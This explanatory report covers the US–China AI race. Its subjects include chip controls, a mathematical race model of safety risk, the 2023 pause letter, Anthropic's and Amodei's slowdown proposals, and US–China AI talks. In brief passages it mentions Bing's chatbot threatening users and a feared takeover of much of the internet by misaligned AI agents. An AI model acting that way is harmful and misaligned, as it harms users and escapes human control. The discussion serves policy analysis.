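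The UBS forecast is weaker support than it looks, because it describes Chinese companies' share of a market whose size the controls limit. If no foreign chips reached China, domestic companies would supply 100% of the market however few chips they made. UBS's 90% and Epoch's 1% could therefore both turn out to be right, with Huawei and other Chinese companies dominating a market that remains very short of chips. The UBS figure is also consistent with the claim that American chips will provide two-thirds of China's computing power at the end of 2027, because the UBS figure covers only new supply, while the two-thirds figure covers everything already installed or rented.

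The controls were only one cause of Huawei's growth. Beijing blocked H200 imports, which suggests that it wanted a domestic chip industry enough to make its own AI companies wait for chips. Washington could probably have slowed that industry a little by allowing more chip sales, but it could not have stopped Beijing from supporting it.

Both arguments could be right about different periods. The restrictions may hold Chinese developers back until about 2028, when Wu expects the worst of the shortage to end, and do much less after that. Whether the delay is worthwhile then depends on how much AI advances before Chinese factories catch up.

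### What would settle the dispute?

Several things that outsiders can observe in 2027 and 2028 would favour one side or the other:

- **The lag on private tests.** If the best Chinese models fall nine to 12 months behind during 2027, the controls are probably working. If the lag stays near six months after a year without large-scale renting, supporters will need a new explanation.
- **Models trained only on Chinese chips.** A T-Head or Huawei model within six months of the frontier, confirmed by independent tests, would be the best evidence for the opponents. The companies would also have to say which chips they used at each stage of training.
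- **Chinese output in absolute terms.** The number of working processors and memory stacks that Chinese factories produce matters much more than Huawei's market share.
- **The size of Chinese training runs.** If leading Chinese models still use around 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP while American ones grow, the shortage is real even if clever engineering hides it for a while.

The rental rule arrived in the same months as better safeguards against distillation, so either could explain a wider gap in 2027. Comparing companies would help separate their effects. Anthropic has accused both Alibaba and Moonshot of distilling Claude, but Alibaba has a large stockpile and its own chips, while Moonshot relies on rented ones. If both fall behind by similar amounts, the safeguards are the more likely cause. If Moonshot falls much further behind, the cause is probably the rental rule.

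## Did the rivalry make frontier development less safe?

Competition probably made frontier development somewhat less safe in 2023, but most of the pressure on American developers came from other American companies. No Chinese model that year was good enough to take customers from OpenAI or Google. China mattered more in the policy debate, where people cited it as a reason not to slow down. By 2026, even people who wanted to slow down made their plans depend on how far ahead of China the United States was.

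### A model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), published at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, presents a simple mathematical version of the argument that racing lowers safety. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team receives a random level of capability, then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins.

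The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended, so if the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30% chance of a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows how capable the others are. The leader is ahead of the second team by Δ and chooses a safety level *s*. To overtake, the second team has to cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, so winning this way is worth about *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The second team stops trying to overtake when these are equal, which gives

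*s* = Δ / *e*

up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader can afford a safety level of only 0.3, which leaves a 70% risk of disaster. It can be more careful if its lead grows or if the teams become less hostile.

Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for races in which teams know less. The table applies these formulas to a case where a team gains as much by dropping all precautions as it would by going from the weakest possible team to the strongest.

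| Teams | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows any team's capability | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if everyone knows everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More enmity between teams raises the risk in every case. More teams also raise it, though the effect can reverse when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. With many teams, the winner is then likely to be capable enough to take precautions and still win.

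Surprisingly, the risk is higher when teams know their position. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more to gain from taking risks than a team that doesn't know its position.

The percentages depend heavily on how much a team gains by cutting corners, so they are not forecasts. If capability counted for twice as much, the risk for two hostile, fully informed teams would fall from 67% to 42%.

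### How well the model fits 2023

The situation in 2023 was fairly close to the model's case of full knowledge. Companies published benchmark scores and could use scaling laws to estimate what a rival could do with a larger training run. Ten years earlier, Armstrong and colleagues had thought developers were in the model's safest case, effectively ignorant of their own capabilities, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build.

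The race model's assumption of a single winner fits frontier AI development badly. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and still had to compete with Claude and Gemini afterwards. A company that expects another chance has less reason to risk everything to be first. But when several powerful AI systems are in use, any of them could cause harm, whereas in the race model only the winner's can.

The human-feedback training that taught chatbots to refuse dangerous requests also made them more useful to ordinary customers, so some safety work had commercial value. Testing for rare, severe risks is closer to the model's assumption that safety work only holds developers back, because it takes time and most customers never notice the result.

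Finally, the model assumes the same enmity between every pair of teams. An American company that loses to another American company loses money and prestige, but many people in Washington would see losing to China as a national defeat.

### What drove the American pace?

The release dates suggest that American companies were mostly reacting to each other. On 6 February 2023 Google announced Bard, its answer to ChatGPT. The next day Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge that he wanted people to know his company had made Google "dance". Ten days later Microsoft limited Bing conversations to five questions each, because in longer ones the chatbot had insulted and threatened users. The harm was minor, but Microsoft had released the chatbot before understanding how it behaved.

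Anthropic had trained a first version of Claude by the spring of 2022 and chose not to release it. It began offering Claude shortly after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and explained in March 2023 that it had done so because the gap between its model and the best public ones had shrunk.

In the safety document it published with GPT-4, OpenAI warned that competition could lower safety standards. It had asked forecasters how to avoid speeding up the race, and they predicted that waiting another six months to release the model would help. OpenAI released it without that delay, but only after more than six months of safety work, so competition had not removed all caution.

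Rivalry with China explains much less about these decisions. Baidu presented Ernie Bot only after the American companies had started reacting to each other, and Chinese models stayed well behind GPT-4 all year. In an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that three to five American companies had been able to build frontier or near-frontier models before DeepSeek's success and that one Chinese company now could too, which implies that no Chinese company could in 2023.

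In the model, adding one Chinese team raises the risk only slightly if that team is no more hostile than the others. With full knowledge and maximum enmity, going from four teams to five raises the risk from 80% to 83%. Halving the enmity among five teams lowers it from 83% to 67%. So if China's entry made the race more dangerous, it probably did so by making the race more hostile.

### The pause letter

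The Future of Life Institute's open letter of 22 March 2023 described AI laboratories as locked in an "out-of-control race". It proposed a verifiable pause on models more powerful than GPT-4. The pause was to include all key developers, so it would have covered Chinese ones too. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, governments were to impose it.

Opponents of a six-month pause soon brought up China. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, told the *Australian Financial Review* in April that a pause would benefit China. In May the Pentagon's chief information officer, John Sherman, said that if the United States stopped, its potential adversaries would not.

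The proposed six-month pause was too short for the United States to lose its lead. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) reports that some experts estimated after ChatGPT's release that the United States was three or more years ahead. It puts China's actual lag at 14 months, more than twice the length of the pause.

The objection is stronger if the pause might have lasted longer than six months, which was only the minimum. Nobody had a way to check whether a Chinese laboratory was secretly training a large model, and the letter's signatories asked for verification without explaining how it would work.

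Some objections to a pause were unrelated to China. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause made little sense in 2023 because developers wouldn't have known what to do with the time. The models of that year could not act coherently on their own or deceive people in any significant way, so he compares studying their dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

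This is a good reason to doubt that a pause would have helped alignment research much. Governments could have used the time to set up testing institutes and write rules, but a six-month pause would have ended in September 2023, before both Biden's executive order and the Bletchley summit. A pause that short would probably have had little effect, good or bad. No major laboratory paused in response to the letter.

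### Slowing down only with a lead

Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Its new scaling policy, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that promise and made pausing depend on whether the company has a significant lead over its competitors. This resembles the model, where a leader with no margin takes no precautions. In practice the condition mostly concerns American rivals, because they have been closer to Anthropic than any Chinese company has.

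In September, Amodei applied similar reasoning to the whole country. He had become convinced that AI companies needed to slow down, partly because AI was beginning to speed up its own development and partly because of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident that July. Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Outside evaluators work inside each frontier company, with access similar to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
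3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, chiefly China.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Amodei thinks China limits the second step, because if companies in democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese developers who haven't slowed down will overtake them.

Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. But most estimates in 2026 put the American lead at four to seven months. If Chinese developers continue at their old speed, a year's delay uses up a year of lead, so by Amodei's own reasoning the United States could manage only about half of even the one-year delay he wants before losing its lead.

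The United States could probably slow down somewhat more in practice, because Chinese developers rely partly on copying and distillation and would slow down too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) accepts part of this argument when he admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

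Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that President Trump opposed slowing AI development because he thought the United States could not risk losing its lead over China. He said that "whoever wins AI wins".

### How large a lead is large enough?

Amodei wants the lead over China to be as large as possible. He would refuse to sell China advanced chips, crack down on smuggling and stop unauthorised distillation, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. He believes these measures would widen the lead significantly over the next three to five years.

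People in Washington told Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, that the United States needed stricter controls to get far enough ahead to slow down comfortably. When Qian asked how far ahead that was, nobody had a clear answer, and Qian argues that this strategy has no stopping point.

Qian calls the collected arguments the "but China" bundle. When tests show that Chinese models are behind, people point to China's other strengths, such as its engineers, electricity, data or ability to spread AI through its economy. Qian thinks most of these matter little for frontier models:

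- **Talent:** Of 100 leading Chinese-origin researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.
- **Electricity:** China generates about twice as much as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and extra power cannot replace missing chips.
- **Data:** Only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese, so developers in both countries train largely on the same Western internet.

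News about the gap in 2026 fits Qian's argument. Chow reported that the American lead seemed to have shrunk to weeks in July, after new releases by Moonshot and Alibaba, although later measurements put it at several months. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Anthropic was calling for tighter controls that same month to extend the lead. A small gap is a reason to get further ahead before slowing down, while a large one is evidence that the controls work, which is a reason to keep them but not in itself a reason to slow down.

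Qian also points out that one way to widen the gap is to speed up American AI development, including by letting AI improve itself, which is what Amodei most wants to slow.

Qian's argument shows that people who want a lead should say what they would do with it, though it does not prove that a lead is useless. They could, for example, say how many months ahead they would need to be before slowing down, and how long they would slow down for. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks for similar details about which capabilities the lead covers and how China would react.

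### Would a larger lead buy safety?

The argument for a larger lead is that it lets a developer spend months testing an AI system and still release it first. In the mathematical model, doubling the lead doubles the leader's safety level until it reaches the maximum. Anthropic also argues that democracies must lead in AI to shape its rules and norms. Tighter chip controls would also help Anthropic commercially, even if nobody used the lead for safety.

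The main weakness in this case is that a national lead and a company's lead are different. The safety of the leading team depends on its margin over the second team, which is usually American. ABC News reported that when Kimi K3 ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index in July 2026, the two models above it belonged to Anthropic and OpenAI. Restricting China's access to chips does not widen Anthropic's margin over OpenAI. A company that slows down alone can lose customers within weeks, even if Chinese developers are far behind.

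American companies can therefore use the national lead for safety only if they slow down together, so Amodei's argument depends on his second step. He acknowledges that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support. The United States has been ahead since 2023, but its companies have not used that lead to slow down together.

Amodei hopes that competition can also raise standards. He says other companies became more interested in a safety practice when Anthropic's new employees told them it was why they had chosen Anthropic. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this effect but objects that Anthropic also pushes its rivals to build more powerful models faster. Amodei concedes that a company can still set an example from second place, though he thinks less effectively. This concession weakens the safety argument for Anthropic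 to stay in front.

Opponents of the restrictions argue that such measures make rivals more hostile. In the model, a policy that doubles the lead but raises enmity from 0.5 to 1 leaves the leader's safety level unchanged. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, called it contradictory for Amodei to want China's cooperation while trying to slow its progress, according to Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026), which carried an article from the state-run *Global Times*.

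Amodei's position isn't strictly contradictory, because countries often negotiate while trying to stay ahead, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they agreed to limit nuclear weapons during the Cold War. But China has little reason to accept a slowdown that would keep it in second place, and American officials would presumably refuse the same offer in China's position.

Chinese officials also worry about American AI. In September 2026 the state security minister, Chen Yixin, named Claude and GPT as examples of models that make it easier to find and exploit security flaws. The American argument that a country can't slow down while its rival advances applies equally to China.

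### What the two governments have agreed

President Biden and President Xi agreed to start government talks on AI when they met in San Francisco on 15 November 2023. The American summary said the talks should address "the risks of advanced AI systems", which suggested a focus on frontier models. Concordia AI noted that China's summary listed AI first among areas of cooperation, while the American one listed it third. Neither government said when the talks would begin.

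American and Chinese officials met once for talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. Officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, and the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese one, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. That November, Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was useful but very narrow, and did not restrict how either country developed AI. The Geneva talks did not continue after Trump took office.

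Trump and Xi revived the idea at their Beijing summit in May 2026. China announced a new AI dialogue as a formal result of the meeting, but the US did not initially issue a matching statement. Both governments confirmed the dialogue when Xi visited Washington in September, and agreed to set up a direct channel for warning each other about AI incidents.

The two September statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differed slightly. The White House said the next exchange would be "by November 2026", while China said "in November". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the White House also announced that the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese statement still used "AI".

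US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he expected the two countries to share good practice for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Sharing such practice would go further than any earlier agreement. Before leaving for the next summit, Bessent said the two sides would advance the dialogue there, Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reported.

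Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to work together against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

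If both sides keep to it, this extends the Lima agreement well beyond nuclear weapons, but it does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. A human who approves every machine recommendation within seconds is still "involved". Kitsch Liao, an Atlantic Council analyst quoted by VOA, warned that commanders could come to rely on such recommendations in wartime unless the two countries define which decisions people must make.

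It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. The presidents discussed AI before the deadline, but the reports from Shenzhen do not describe a separate meeting of the dialogue or any agreement on testing models. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

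### Did the chip rules damage the talks?

New chip restrictions have not stopped US and Chinese leaders from talking about AI. The United States tightened its controls on 17 October 2023, four weeks before Biden and Xi agreed to start their dialogue. It issued the rule on rented chips on 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Two Chinese ministries objected to that rule, but Xi still met Trump and called for cooperation on AI safety.

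The restrictions may do more damage at the next stage. Exchanging test methods can reveal what a country's best models can do and where their safeguards fail, which the other country could use against it. Analysts told CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) that the new chip rule would test an already fragile relationship. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) describes Washington's choice between making deals with China and strictly enforcing the controls, and expects something in between.

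Distrust is one reason the talks have produced so little. Another, Asia Society argues, is that neither country has an institution with both the skill to test frontier models and the authority to act on the results. In the United States, CAISI has the most experience testing them but cannot stop a release, and in June 2026 officials reportedly told it to pause publishing its evaluations. Bessent has the president's support, but his department does not usually handle AI. China also lacks a body with clear authority to evaluate frontier risks.

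This seems to explain part of the failure after Geneva, where diplomats and security officials led both delegations. It doesn't explain all of it, because a government that considered the talks urgent could have sent people who tested models.

Asia Society suggests that the two countries first discuss biological and nuclear misuse, since neither wants AI to help terrorists or other states with such weapons. The US government has relevant experience because it has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks since April 2024. Cyberattacks are harder to discuss because each country suspects the other of carrying them out.

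Asia Society expects even a limited set of agreements to take at least one or two years. Amodei fears that within six to 12 months of his September essay, a group of misaligned AI agents could be capable of taking over much of the internet. If he is roughly right, the talks will be too slow to help with the first serious danger, and companies will have to rely on their own precautions and whatever their governments require.
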